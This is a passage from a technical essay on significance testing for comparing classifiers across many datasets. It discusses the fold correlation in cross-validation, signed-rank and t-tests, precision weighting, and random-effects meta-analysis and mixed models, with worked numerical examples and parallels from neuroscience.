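The researcher cannot estimate how strongly the 100 measurements are correlated from those measurements alone, because they all contain the same common error c_i. She has seen only one value of that error, so she cannot tell whether an average of −1.94 points reflects a true difference of −1.94 and no common error, or a true difference of −1.00 and a common error of −0.94. To learn how much the common error varies, she would need new datasets from the same source so that she could measure the variance of the averages directly.

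Standard estimation methods do not solve this problem. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Corani and Benavoli proved that for equally correlated measurements it always gives ρ = 0, whatever the data. The best-fitting mean is x̄_i itself, which leaves no common error to explain. After choosing the best mean and variance for each possible ρ, the log-likelihood equals a constant plus

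½ log [(1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

This expression does not depend on the measurements and is highest at ρ = 0, so the estimate of ρ is zero no matter how many measurements there are. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that tried to estimate ρ along with the other parameters would fail for the same reason.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved more generally that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation estimate is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. They considered the errors on individual examples rather than the averages for whole folds. The variance then has three components: the variance of a single error, the covariance between errors in the same test fold, and the covariance between errors in different folds. Estimators that ignore the correlations can, in their words, "grossly underestimate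 variance".

Papers on comparing classifiers often attribute the impossibility result to Nadeau and Bengio. Benavoli and colleagues and Corani and colleagues both cite them for the statement that the correlation has no unbiased estimator. However, Bengio and Grandvalet published the theorem, which is about the variance of k-fold cross-validation, a year later. The correlated t-test and the rule for choosing ρ do come from Nadeau and Bengio.

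### The rule ρ = 1/k

Since ρ cannot be estimated from the data, Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with n_te/n_tot, where n_te is the number of test examples and n_tot the size of the whole dataset. They intended this rule for a procedure in which the researcher draws a new random test set each time, so that, unlike in k-fold cross-validation, an example can be in several test sets or in none. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later researchers borrowed the rule for cross-validation.

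A simple case shows why the rule is plausible for random splits. Suppose both algorithms are so stable that their classifiers hardly change from one training set to another. Two measurements are then correlated only because their test sets share examples. The correlation then equals the fraction of examples that two random test sets share on average, which is n_te/n_tot.

In cross-validation, test folds from the same run share no examples, so by the same reasoning the correlation between their results would be zero for stable algorithms. Folds from different runs share 1/k of their examples on average. With ten runs of ten folds, each measurement is paired with 99 others, 90 of them from different runs, so 1/k is a sensible correlation for most pairs. With a single run, using 1/k exaggerates the uncertainty for stable algorithms. For unstable algorithms, overlapping training sets add further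 correlation, and 1/k may be too low.

Corani and Benavoli instead interpret the rule as representing the overlap between training sets. They add that repeated runs create a second correlation, from overlapping test sets, which researchers usually ignore because no available method represents it. Under either interpretation, pairs of folds from the same run should have a different correlation from pairs from different runs, but the formula for v_i uses one value for both.

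For anneal, the difference remains significant at the 0.05 level as long as ρ is below about 0.27, so a moderate error in the rule would not change the conclusion. The p-values for hepatitis and soybean are just below 0.05, so a slightly larger ρ would make those differences non-significant.

Another weakness is that ρ = 1/k depends only on the number of folds. It gives the same correlation for two decision tree algorithms on 100 examples as for two versions of naive Bayes on 100,000. For all 54 datasets, v_i is 0.121 × s_i². Any real differences in fold correlation between datasets are therefore missing from v_i and from any dataset weights based on it.

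### How well tests on one dataset perform

Dietterich tried several significance tests on artificial problems in which he knew the null hypothesis was true. He simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, one better on half of the population and the other better by the same amount on the other half. A random test set rarely contains exactly equal numbers from both halves, so one algorithm usually appears to be ahead. Dietterich drew many datasets from this population and counted how often each test found a significant difference.

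Dietterich warned against two tests. One was a t-test on repeated random splits, at the time the most popular method in machine learning. It treats the results as independent even though the splits have overlapping training sets and overlapping test sets. It performed so badly that he left it out of his later experiments. The other was a test for the difference between two proportions, which ignores the fact that both classifiers are tested on the same examples. Its error rate was unacceptable in some of the simulations. The ordinary t-test on ten-fold cross-validation did much better in the simulations, but its error rate was consistently elevated in the experiments with real learning algorithms.

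Dietterich used synthetic data to compare overlapping training sets with entirely separate ones, and traced the problem to the average difference. The overlap made the t-test underestimate the variance of the differences only slightly, but their average was occasionally far from the true value, which produced the large values of t. An error shared by all the differences would have this effect, because it would shift their average and barely change their spread.

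Dietterich's remedy was the 5×2 cv test. The researcher splits the dataset in half, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, and repeats this five times with new splits. Each repetition gives two differences in accuracy, from which she estimates the variance, and she then averages the five estimates. The numerator of t is only one of the ten differences, not their mean. The test had an acceptable rate of Type I errors, and Dietterich recommended it for algorithms that are practical to run ten times. For those that can be run only once, he recommended McNemar's test, which counts the test examples that only one of the two classifiers gets right. A drawback of the 5×2 cv test is that each algorithm trains on only half of the data, and Dietterich admitted that some of the independence assumptions behind the test are false.

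The correlated t-test keeps the mean of all the measurements but enlarges its standard error. Corani and Benavoli report that its Type I error rate is much closer to the chosen significance level than that of the ordinary t-test. They cite experiments by Nadeau and Bengio, and later ones by Remco Bouckaert that used standard cross-validation. This is good evidence that the correction is better than none, but the error rate may still differ from the chosen level, and the experiments do not guarantee that 1/k suits every pair of algorithms.

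More recently, researchers have looked for an estimate that depends on the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, began by proving that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, not the error of the particular model the researcher has trained. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to use one model, but it suits a comparison of learning algorithms, because δ_i is also an average over fresh datasets.

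Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing. In one case in the journal version (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2023), they had to widen the intervals by a factor of about 1.6 to reach the intended coverage. The 1/k rule gives a similar factor, 1.45, for one run of ten-fold cross-validation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 1.6 applies to the error of one model rather than the difference between two.

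Their solution is nested cross-validation. The researcher sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on that fold. She repeats this many times. After she subtracts the part due to noise in the held-out fold, the typical size of the discrepancy indicates how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true error. This is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, which rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every distribution, but not one that works well in many practical cases. Nested cross-validation requires far more training than ordinary cross-validation, whereas the 1/k rule needs only the measurements the researcher already has.

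## What is lost when all averages count equally

Dataset averages differ from one another for two reasons. The true difference δ_i varies from dataset to dataset with variance σ_0², and each average misses its true difference by an error with variance v_i. If the errors are independent of the true differences, the variances add up:

Var(x̄_i) = σ_0² + v_i

Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, use the same sum for brain recordings, with people in place of datasets. The first term is the same for every dataset, but the second varies. The two-step test uses only the averages, so it doesn't separate the two terms. This does surprisingly little harm to its error rate, but it reduces precision and limits what a researcher can conclude from the result.

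### Why the error rate survives

The t-test takes its standard error from the scatter of the averages. If S² is their sample variance, the squared standard error of their mean is S²/q. When the averages are independent and have the same expected value but unequal variances, the expected value of S² is

E(S²) = σ_0² + (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_q) / q

The actual variance of the mean is exactly this quantity divided by q, so the squared standard error is right on average. Its calculation doesn't use any v_i, but it still accounts for measurement noise because that noise adds to the spread of the averages. Dowding and Haufe credit this result to Mumford and Nichols and conclude that the t-test is valid whether or not the true effects vary.

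Even when the standard error is right on average, t may not follow its usual distribution. Very unequal noise tends to make the test too cautious. Suppose that nine of ten averages are exactly zero and the tenth, which has all the noise, is a. The mean is then a/10 and the standard error is |a|/10, so t is either 1 or −1 for any nonzero a and can never reach the critical value of 2.26.

The signed-rank test does not require the averages to be identically distributed. *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test*, a manual page for the statistics program StatsDirect, lists the test's assumptions: the differences are independent, each has a symmetric distribution, all have the same mean, and the scale is at least an interval scale. Corani and colleagues object that the test treats the averages as independent and identically distributed, which they are not, because their standard errors differ, but the listed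 assumptions do not include equal variances.

If the null hypothesis is true and every average has a distribution symmetric around zero, some wide and some narrow, then an average of a given size is as likely to be positive as negative. The ranks depend only on the sizes, so each rank is equally likely to go to R+ or R−, and the critical values assume nothing more. The noisiest datasets may get the top ranks in every experiment, but the signs of their averages are still random, so with ten datasets the test still rejects a true null hypothesis 4.9% of the time.

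Corani and colleagues' own simulations are consistent with this. When the true differences were centred on zero, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of cases, for every number of datasets from 10 to 50.

The assumptions that matter are independence and symmetry. Including two versions of the same dataset violates independence. Symmetry can fail more subtly, when the noise is related to the true differences. For example, one algorithm might be two points better on small, noisy datasets and two points worse on an equal number of large, precisely measured ones, so that the average difference is zero. The noisy datasets tend to have the higher ranks, but noise also gives some of them the wrong sign, and this effect is stronger. The algorithm that does better on the noisy datasets therefore tends to get the smaller rank sum, and with enough datasets the signed-rank test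 will reject too often. The t-test does not have this bias, because the expected value of the mean is still zero.

### Precision

If the researcher knew σ_0² and every v_i, she could estimate δ_0 more precisely by giving each average a weight proportional to 1/(σ_0² + v_i). Of all weighted means, this one has the smallest variance. The two variances are

plain mean: [(σ_0² + v_1) + … + (σ_0² + v_q)] / q²

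optimally weighted mean: 1 / [1/(σ_0² + v_1) + … + 1/(σ_0² + v_q)]

Of ten datasets, five might have a standard error of 0.005 (half a percentage point) and five a standard error of 0.04 (four points). If σ_0 is 0.01, the total variance is 0.000125 for a precise dataset and 0.0017 for a noisy one. The plain mean then has a variance of 0.0000913, which is 3.9 times the weighted mean's variance of 0.0000233. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of datasets if the mix stays the same, so the researcher would need 39 datasets to make the plain mean as precise as the weighted mean is with ten.

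In this example, she would get a more precise estimate by dropping the five noisy datasets. The plain mean of the five precise ones has a variance of 0.000025, little more than a quarter of the variance for all ten. The optimal weights keep the noisy datasets but together give them 7% of the total weight.

With σ_0 = 0.05, the total variances are 0.002525 and 0.0041, and the ratio falls to 1.06. Most of the uncertainty now comes from which datasets happen to be in the collection, so a precisely measured dataset is only slightly more informative than a noisy one. Using only the five precise datasets would now raise the variance by about half.

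The table shows how quickly the advantage of weighting disappears as the true differences vary more. The spreads and standard errors are in percentage points. The last column gives the corresponding factor for the signed-rank test, which is how many times as many datasets it needs to match the power of a test on the optimally weighted mean. This factor is calculated for large collections with the same mix of datasets.

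| Between-dataset spread σ_0 | Standard error, plain mean | Standard error, weighted mean | Variance ratio, plain to weighted | Factor for the signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

When the noise is very uneven, the signed-rank test loses much less than the plain mean, because a noisy dataset can produce a very large average but its rank cannot exceed q. Demšar recommended the test for this resistance to outliers, which holds whether an outlier comes from an unusual dataset or from bad measurement.

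Ranking does not solve the problem, though, because noise also makes averages large, and large averages get high ranks, so the least reliable signs tend to count the most. Suppose that σ_0 is one point and the first algorithm is better by one point on average. A precise dataset then has an 81% chance of showing the first algorithm ahead, and a noisy dataset only 60%. But the noisy dataset's average is larger in absolute value than the precise one's 78% of the time. On average, the five noisy datasets hold about 63% of the rank total, though they should get only 7% of the weight.

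Weighting all averages equally can reduce power considerably. In the same situation, with the variances known, a test on the weighted mean would detect the one-point advantage 54% of the time, and a test on the plain mean 18% of the time. If σ_0 were five points, both tests would have less than 10% power. Weighting would not help much in that case, and the researcher would need more datasets.

### Noise or real variation?

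Averaging also removes the means of telling measurement error from real variation between datasets, and this can matter even if all the datasets are equally noisy. Consider ten averages, in percentage points:

−1.6, −0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.5, 4.4

The averages have a mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 1.83 and a standard error of the mean of 0.58. The two negative averages have ranks 2 and 5, so T is 7 and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.037.

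Two different situations could have produced these numbers. In one, the first algorithm is 1.5 points better on every dataset, and the averages scatter because each has a standard error of 1.83 points. In the other, each average is accurate to 0.2 points, and the first algorithm really is four points better on some datasets and worse on others. Both situations give the same p-value but different forecasts for a new dataset. The table assumes that the true mean difference is 1.5 points and that the true differences are normally distributed, and it subtracts v_i from the variance of the averages to get σ_0².

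| Standard error of each average | Share of the scatter due to noise | σ_0 | New datasets on which the second algorithm is better | Standard error of the mean over these ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1% | 1.82 | 20% | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 30% | 1.53 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 1.50 | 67% | 1.05 | 8% | 0.47 |
| 1.83 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.58 |

Someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem would want to know which row applies. If the top row applies, she should test both algorithms on her own data, because the second has a one in five chance of being better. If the bottom row applies, she has no such reason to test both, although 1.5 is an uncertain estimate.

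The last column is about the narrower question of which algorithm is better on average over these ten datasets. Only measurement error matters there, because nobody is generalising to others. If the averages are accurate to 0.2 points, the average difference is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.06. The two-step test would still use a standard error of 0.58, because it treats all the scatter as uncertainty. The precision argument for weighting does not apply to this question either, because an average over a fixed collection counts each dataset equally by definition, however badly the researcher has measured some of them.

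Researchers who analyse brain scans face the same limitation. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* (Roels, Loeys and Moerkerke, 2015) points out that under the equal-variance approach, the variability within people and the variability between them "cannot be disentangled". Similarly, when a machine learning paper reports only the dataset averages, readers can repeat the signed-rank test but cannot tell which row of the table above applies to the results.

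### What the fold correlation changes

The fold correlation ρ has no effect on the p-value of the two-step test. If every dataset has the same number of folds and runs, ρ also doesn't change the order of the sampling variances, so the datasets keep the same ranking by precision. For ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, v_i is 0.121 × s_i² with ρ = 0.1, and 0.01 × s_i² if a researcher ignores the correlation. The first is 12.1 times the second for every dataset.

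The choice of ρ changes how much of the scatter she attributes to noise. Suppose the within-dataset spread was 4.3 points on each of the ten datasets above. With ρ = 0.1, each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, noise explains two-thirds of the scatter, and the second algorithm should be better on about 8% of new datasets. With ρ = 0, the standard error is 0.43 points, noise explains only 6% of the scatter, and the forecast rises to 20%. With ρ = 0.15, the sampling variance would exceed the observed scatter, leaving no sign of real variation. These forecasts therefore have the same weakness as the 1/k rule.

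The correlation also affects the weights, unless σ_0 is zero, in which case a factor common to all the v_i cancels out of them. In the earlier example, where the standard errors are 0.5 and four points, ignoring the correlation would give 0.14 and 1.15 instead. With σ_0 held at one point, the researcher would then believe that equal weighting increases the variance by 18%, when it actually almost quadruples it.

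The v_i no longer have a common factor if the design differs between datasets. Some studies use more splits for small datasets, which changes n from one dataset to the next, and ρ changes too if the share of examples in the test set differs. The extra splits make the v_i more equal, but they cannot reduce the error that all measurements on a dataset share.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about this for longer than machine learning researchers. In a typical experiment, each person responds to the same stimulus many times. The usual analysis averages each person's responses and applies a t-test to the averages. People correspond to datasets and trials correspond to cross-validation measurements, although trials are usually closer to independent.

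McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, defend the simple analysis against multilevel models, which analyse all the individual measurements together and estimate the variation within and between people. They show that the two methods give the same test result if everyone contributes the same number of measurements. In one simulated experiment with 12 participants and ten responses each, both methods gave t = 2.51 and p = 0.029.

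McNabb and Murayama also explain why an influential earlier paper by Aarts and colleagues reported that the simple method lost up to 40% of its power. That figure was a relative loss, so a fall from 8% to 7% would count as 12.5%. More importantly, Aarts and colleagues tested the multilevel model with a likelihood-ratio test, which rejects too many true null hypotheses when there are few participants. McNabb and Murayama repeated the simulation and found that the multilevel model's extra power came with more Type I errors. With a more suitable t-test, the multilevel model had no advantage. More than 20% of the multilevel models also ran into estimation problems when there were few participants and only a tenth of the total variance was between them.

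The equivalence between the two-step test and a multilevel model requires equal variances within datasets as well as equal numbers of measurements. Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation ensure only the equal numbers, by giving every dataset exactly 100 measurements. The multilevel models that McNabb and Murayama fitted have a single within-person variance for everyone, so equal numbers of measurements make all the v_i equal, and equal weights are then optimal. In machine learning, the within-dataset spread can differ several-fold between datasets with the same number of measurements. McNabb and Murayama's result shows that a multilevel model gains nothing merely by using all the measurements, but it does not show that unequal variances are harmless. They recommend weighting by precision when the number of measurements varies substantially.

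Dowding and Haufe simulated data with unequal variances for five or 20 people under two conditions, with 50 to 80 measurements per condition. The standard deviation of a person's measurements ranged from 0.5 to 2. In one version, the true effect was the same for everyone, and in the other it varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared several tests, including the t-test on the averages and tests that weight each person by the inverse of the variance.

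The weighted tests had the highest power, and the t-test on the averages had less. In a further simulation with 20 people, weighting also gave considerably higher power than the signed-rank test. The error rates were less favourable to weighting:

| Test | Rejections of a true null hypothesis when effects vary between people |
|---|---|
| t-test on the averages, 5 or 20 people | 5% |
| Weighted by σ_0² + v_i, 20 people | 5% |
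| Weighted by σ_0² + v_i, 5 people | 9% |
| Tests that ignore variation between people | up to 26% |

The 9% arises because five people are too few for a reliable estimate of σ_0. Some of the weighted test's extra power with five people also comes from the small sample, because the test compares its statistic with a critical value of 1.96, whereas a t-test on five averages requires 2.78. The formulas above indicate how much of the gain comes from the weights themselves. With Dowding and Haufe's settings, the plain mean's variance is roughly 75% above the optimum if the true effect is constant, but only about 15% above it if the effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.2.

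Beckmann (2003), in *Numerical simulation*, used variances from a real brain-imaging study to calculate how much the expected test statistic increases when a model allows each person a separate variance instead of assuming equal variances. When the spread between people was about the same as the average standard deviation within them, and a few people had unusually noisy data, the increase was 7–14%, which corresponds to a variance ratio of 1.14 to 1.30. The increase was much larger when people differed less from one another, approached zero when they differed much more, and was smaller without the unusually noisy people. Across some 50,000 locations in the brain, with the two spreads equal, the increase exceeded 5% at only about 2% of locations.

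Dowding and Haufe note that researchers disagree about the size of the improvement, and attribute this to differences in the number of trials per person relative to the number of people. Studies with other measures of success mostly favour keeping the variances. Roels and colleagues found that modelling each person's variability gave a better balance between false positives and false negatives in tests that assume normal errors. Bossier, Seurinck and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Study-Level Inference Models and Study Set Size*, repeatedly drew small groups from the brain scans of 1,400 adolescents, treated each group as a separate study, and combined the studies. The combined results agreed best with those from a large independent group when the individual studies used both variances.

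The gains from weighting averages unequally could be larger in machine learning than in brain imaging. Participants in a brain-imaging study do the same task on the same kind of equipment, but a collection of datasets may include one with about a hundred examples and another with tens of thousands.

Equal weights are safer when people's effects are strongly correlated with their standard errors. Dowding and Haufe simulated a perfect correlation and found that weighting by precision systematically favoured people with small effects or large ones, depending on the correlation's direction. This biased the estimate and dramatically increased false positives. Equal weighting avoided the problem. Dowding and Haufe also found strong correlations of this kind in real recordings from 18 people braking in a driving simulator, at almost every moment after the car in front began to brake, so they gave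 everyone the same weight in their own analysis.

With classifiers, the size of an accuracy difference could easily be related to its standard error. Small datasets tend to give noisy averages, and a simple algorithm may do relatively well on them because it has less to learn from the data. A weighted mean would then mostly describe the large datasets. Before using weights, a researcher should check for this relationship, and Dowding and Haufe suggest doing so with a rank correlation.

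### When the loss is large

The loss of precision depends on the total variances σ_0² + v_i, not on the sampling variances alone. The plain mean's variance, relative to the optimum, equals the average of the total variances multiplied by the average of their reciprocals. If the largest total variance is r times the smallest, this ratio cannot exceed

(1 + r)² / (4r)

and it reaches this limit when half of the datasets have the smallest variance and half the largest, as in the example with ten datasets. This gives a convenient rule. If no dataset has a standard error greater than σ_0, then r is at most 2, and equal weighting raises the variance by at most 12.5%. If the largest standard error is twice σ_0, the variance can be up to 80% above the optimum, and if it is three times σ_0, up to three times the optimum. These are worst cases. A single noisy dataset among many precise ones does less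 damage.

The researcher can estimate σ_0² by subtracting the average v_i from the variance of the dataset averages, although the estimate will be very rough with 10 or 15 datasets. Guessing it from how similar the algorithms are is unreliable. Two variants of the same algorithm probably have true differences that vary little, which makes σ_0 small, but they also agree on most examples, which makes the v_i small.

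For separating noise from real variation, the average v_i matters more than how unequal the v_i are. If the average v_i is a tenth of the variance of the dataset averages, treating all the scatter as real overstates σ_0 by about 5%, which hardly affects a forecast. If it is half, σ_0 is overstated by 41%, and the researcher will expect the apparently worse algorithm to win on new datasets more often than it would.

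## Significance tests that keep the variances

A test that used the sampling variances v_i would avoid much of this loss, and such tests exist. Medical researchers have used one since the 1980s to combine clinical trials of unequal precision, and a statistician applied another to raw benchmark results in 2011. Benavoli and colleagues write that there is "no direct NHST" (null-hypothesis significance test) that takes the cross-validation results of many datasets and decides which classifier is better, which would mean that anyone who wants a significance test has to average first. That is the usual practice in machine learning, but these tests make it unnecessary.

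### Random-effects meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same question. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and estimates how much. Each dataset can be treated as a study with result x̄_i and squared standard error v_i, taken from the correlated t-test. The variance of the true effects across datasets is then σ_0².

If the researcher knew σ_0², she could use the optimal weights, 1/(σ_0² + v_i). To estimate it, she can use a formula that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986, which Dowding and Haufe describe as the default in many meta-analysis programs. She starts by pretending that σ_0² is zero, so that each dataset has the weight w_i = 1/v_i, and calculates the weighted mean x̄_w. The heterogeneity statistic Q measures how far the averages lie from it:

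Q = w_1(x̄_1 − x̄_w)² + … + w_q(x̄_q − x̄_w)²

Each term divides a squared distance by the sampling variance of that average. If the averages differ only through measurement error, Q should be around q − 1. A larger value suggests that the true differences vary, and the excess gives the estimate

σ_0² = [Q − (q − 1)] / [W − (w_1² + … + w_q²)/W]

where W is the sum of the weights. If Q is below q − 1, she sets σ_0² to zero. When every dataset has the same v_i, the formula reduces to the variance of the averages minus v_i, the subtraction behind the earlier forecasts for ten datasets.

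She then recalculates the mean with the weights 1/(σ_0² + v_i). The squared standard error of this mean is one divided by the sum of the weights. She divides the mean by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

A large σ_0² makes the weights much more even. The averages and p-values that Benavoli and colleagues list for naive Bayes against aode imply standard errors from about 0.1 percentage points on the hepatitis dataset to 5.4 points on squash-unstored. With σ_0 = 0, hepatitis would get about 2,600 times the weight of squash-unstored. But the 54 averages have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, little of which is due to measurement error. With σ_0 at three points, hepatitis gets about four times the weight of squash-unstored.

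The normal distribution ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of σ_0², which matters when there are few datasets. The Knapp–Hartung correction takes the squared standard error from the scatter of the averages around the weighted mean m:

[w_1(x̄_1 − m)² + … + w_q(x̄_q − m)²] / [(q − 1)W]

The w_i are the final weights and W is their sum. The researcher compares the ratio to a t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. If all the weights are equal, this is exactly the ordinary t-test on the dataset averages. The t-test in the two-step procedure is therefore a random-effects meta-analysis that weights every dataset equally.

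### Four datasets

Suppose a researcher measures differences in accuracy between two algorithms of 1.2, 1.0, 1.4 and −6.0 percentage points on four datasets. The standard errors are 0.4 points for the first three and 5.0 points for the fourth. The first three results clearly favour the first algorithm. The fourth has a 95% interval from about −16 to 4 points, so it is compatible with a wide range of true differences, including 1.2.

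The plain mean is −0.6 points, which puts the second algorithm ahead. The signed-rank test gives the fourth dataset the highest rank, so R+ is 6, R− is 4 and the p-value is 0.875. (With four datasets, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if one algorithm wins on all of them.)

For the meta-analysis, the initial weights are 6.25 for each of the first three datasets and 0.04 for the fourth, so the fourth has 0.2% of the total weight. The weighted mean is +1.18 points. Q is 2.6, of which the fourth dataset contributes 2.1. Since Q is below 3, the estimate of σ_0² is zero and the weights do not change.

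The table compares the methods, with estimates and standard errors in percentage points. Two of them are variants that Dowding and Haufe discuss. One keeps the plain mean but calculates its standard error from the v_i. The other, Stouffer's method, divides each average by its standard error, adds up the ratios and divides the sum by √q.

| Method | Uses the v_i | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | p-value |
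|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on the averages | no | −0.60 | 1.80 | −0.3 | 0.76 |
| Signed-rank test | no | | | | 0.875 |
| Plain mean, standard error from the v_i | yes | −0.60 | 1.26 | −0.5 | 0.63 |
| Stouffer's method | yes | | | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| Meta-analysis, normal distribution | yes | +1.18 | 0.23 | 5.1 | 0.0000003 |
| Meta-analysis, Knapp–Hartung | yes | +1.18 | 0.21 | 5.5 | 0.012 |

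All six methods are significance tests, so significance testing itself cannot be the reason some of them miss the first algorithm's advantage. The first two miss it because they do not take the standard errors as input, and the third because it uses them only to test the mean, not to calculate it. Any other reason to distrust p-values would apply to all six rows.

Bayesian methods can also lose this information. The Bayesian signed-rank test uses the same q averages as the ordinary version, so it would also weight the fourth dataset as if it were precisely measured.

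Stouffer's method has a different weakness, because its null hypothesis, that the true difference is zero on every dataset, can be false even when δ_0 is zero. In Dowding and Haufe's simulations, it was one of the tests whose error rates were too high when effects varied between people.

### Why four datasets are too few

The standard error of 0.23 points depends on σ_0 being zero, and four datasets are very weak evidence for that. If σ_0 were half a point, datasets with these standard errors would still give an estimate of zero about a third of the time. A 95% confidence interval for σ_0, calculated from the distribution of Q, runs from zero to almost 13 points. The next table shows how the result depends on σ_0, in percentage points.

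| Assumed σ_0 | Weight of the fourth dataset | Weighted mean | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.18 | 0.23 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.16 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.09 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.8 |

The weighted mean hardly changes until σ_0 reaches two points, but the difference is no longer significant when σ_0 is only one point. The researcher has good reason to discard the plain mean of −0.6, but much less reason to report a p-value of 0.0000003 for a claim about new datasets.

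The Knapp–Hartung correction gives a more sensible p-value of 0.012 because it uses a t distribution, whose critical value for three degrees of freedom is 3.18 instead of 1.96. Its standard error is slightly smaller here than the uncorrected one, so it doesn't make the test more cautious. This happens whenever the averages scatter less than their standard errors predict.

Dowding and Haufe consider the DerSimonian–Laird estimate acceptable for a moderate to large number of people. They warn that with few people, the estimate varies so much that p-values may be too small. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes σ_0² too large on average, which raises p-values.

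### Two applications from 2026

Park, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, used this method to compare classifiers. Their model, developed at the company Ataraxis AI, predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They tested it on groups of patients from several hospitals and resampled the patients in each group to get standard errors. They then combined the differences in AUC using the DerSimonian–Laird estimate and the Knapp–Hartung correction.

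One comparison, with a marker of cell growth that pathologists assess by eye, had only three groups with 237 patients in total. The model's AUC was 0.216 higher than the marker's, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.317. A normal distribution would have given an interval less than half as wide, from about 0.17 to 0.26. Park and colleagues did not have to assume a fold correlation, because they compared trained classifiers on patients they had not used for training. A comparison of learning algorithms by cross-validation would have to assume one.

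*Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (Davis, 2026) combined 20 datasets of brain recordings in which the task was to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. Davis paired six ordinary classification methods with Bayesian counterparts that used the same features, and found an average difference in AUC of −0.0002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0021 to 0.0017. The prediction interval, the range in which the difference on a new dataset should lie, ran from −0.0049 to 0.0044, so the choice between the two should rarely change AUC by more than 0.005.

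σ_0 remains uncertain even with 20 datasets. For the AUC, Q was 17.6 with 19 degrees of freedom, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate would be zero. Davis used restricted maximum likelihood, an iterative alternative, and obtained 0.0020, which accounts for most of the width of the prediction interval. One of his two significant results was that the Bayesian methods gave better calibrated probabilities (p = 0.04), but leaving out a single dataset made this result non-significant in 11 of 20 cases.

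Davis's standard errors do not measure the uncertainty from cross-validation. He averaged the fold results before computing each dataset's effect and standard error from the six differences between paired methods. All six pairs used the same test subjects, so an error that shifts every difference on a dataset would not show up in its standard error. The study weights datasets by how well the six differences agree, not by v_i.

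### Mixed models fitted to the raw results

A meta-analysis still reduces each dataset to two numbers, x̄_i and v_i. Dowding and Haufe note that if the errors are normal and their variances known, the result is mathematically equivalent to a model of all the measurements, so the reduction loses nothing. A researcher who wants to analyse the raw results in one step can use a linear mixed model (another name for the multilevel models used in neuroscience), with the algorithms as fixed effects and the datasets as random effects.

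Eugster (2011), in *Benchmark Experiments*, fitted such a model to 31,500 error rates, from six learning algorithms on 21 datasets with 250 bootstrap samples each. It describes each error rate as the sum of five parts:

- the algorithm's mean error rate
- the difficulty of the dataset
- how well the algorithm suits that dataset
- the difficulty of the particular bootstrap sample
- remaining noise

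The third part corresponds to σ_0, because it makes the difference between two algorithms vary from dataset to dataset. An F-test checks whether the algorithms differ at all, and simultaneous confidence intervals show which pairs do. Support vector machines and random forests had mean error rates of 11.0% and 11.4%, and both were significantly better than classification trees (17.5%), neural networks (18.9%) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (19.5%).

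The dissertation draws on joint work with Torsten Hothorn and Friedrich Leisch, also published as the journal article *Domain-Based Benchmark Experiments*. The test contradicts the claim by Benavoli and colleagues because it takes the individual results from many datasets and returns a decision about the algorithms. The results came from bootstrap resampling, but the same model can take cross-validation results.

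However, Eugster's model has a single noise variance for all 21 datasets, and each dataset has the same number of measurements. McNabb and Murayama showed that under these conditions a mixed model gives the same t as a t-test on the averages. So for two algorithms, Eugster's analysis would be no more precise than the two-step test unless the model allowed some datasets to be noisier than others.

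Mixed models can allow this. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, define them with a general covariance matrix for the errors, which can contain a separate variance for each dataset and a fixed correlation ρ between measurements on the same dataset. Their likelihood ratio test compares two fits of the model, one with the difference between the algorithms set to zero and one without this restriction, and rejects the null hypothesis if the restriction makes the data much less probable. With such a covariance matrix, this would be the direct test that Benavoli and colleagues found missing.

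Hagmann and colleagues applied simpler mixed models to individual texts within a dataset. They compared a standard method of training a language model to summarise news articles with a newer one that had reported better results. When they took the best version of each, the newer method was slightly but significantly ahead, with 44.7 against 44.2 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. When they included all 30 combinations of settings and random starting points for the newer method, it scored 41.1, significantly worse than the standard method. One setting explained 15% of the variance in the newer method's scores and the random starting point explained less than 1%, which a single average would not have shown. Someone who can tune that setting may still prefer the newer method, because its best version scored higher.

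### A mixed model that repeats the pooling mistake

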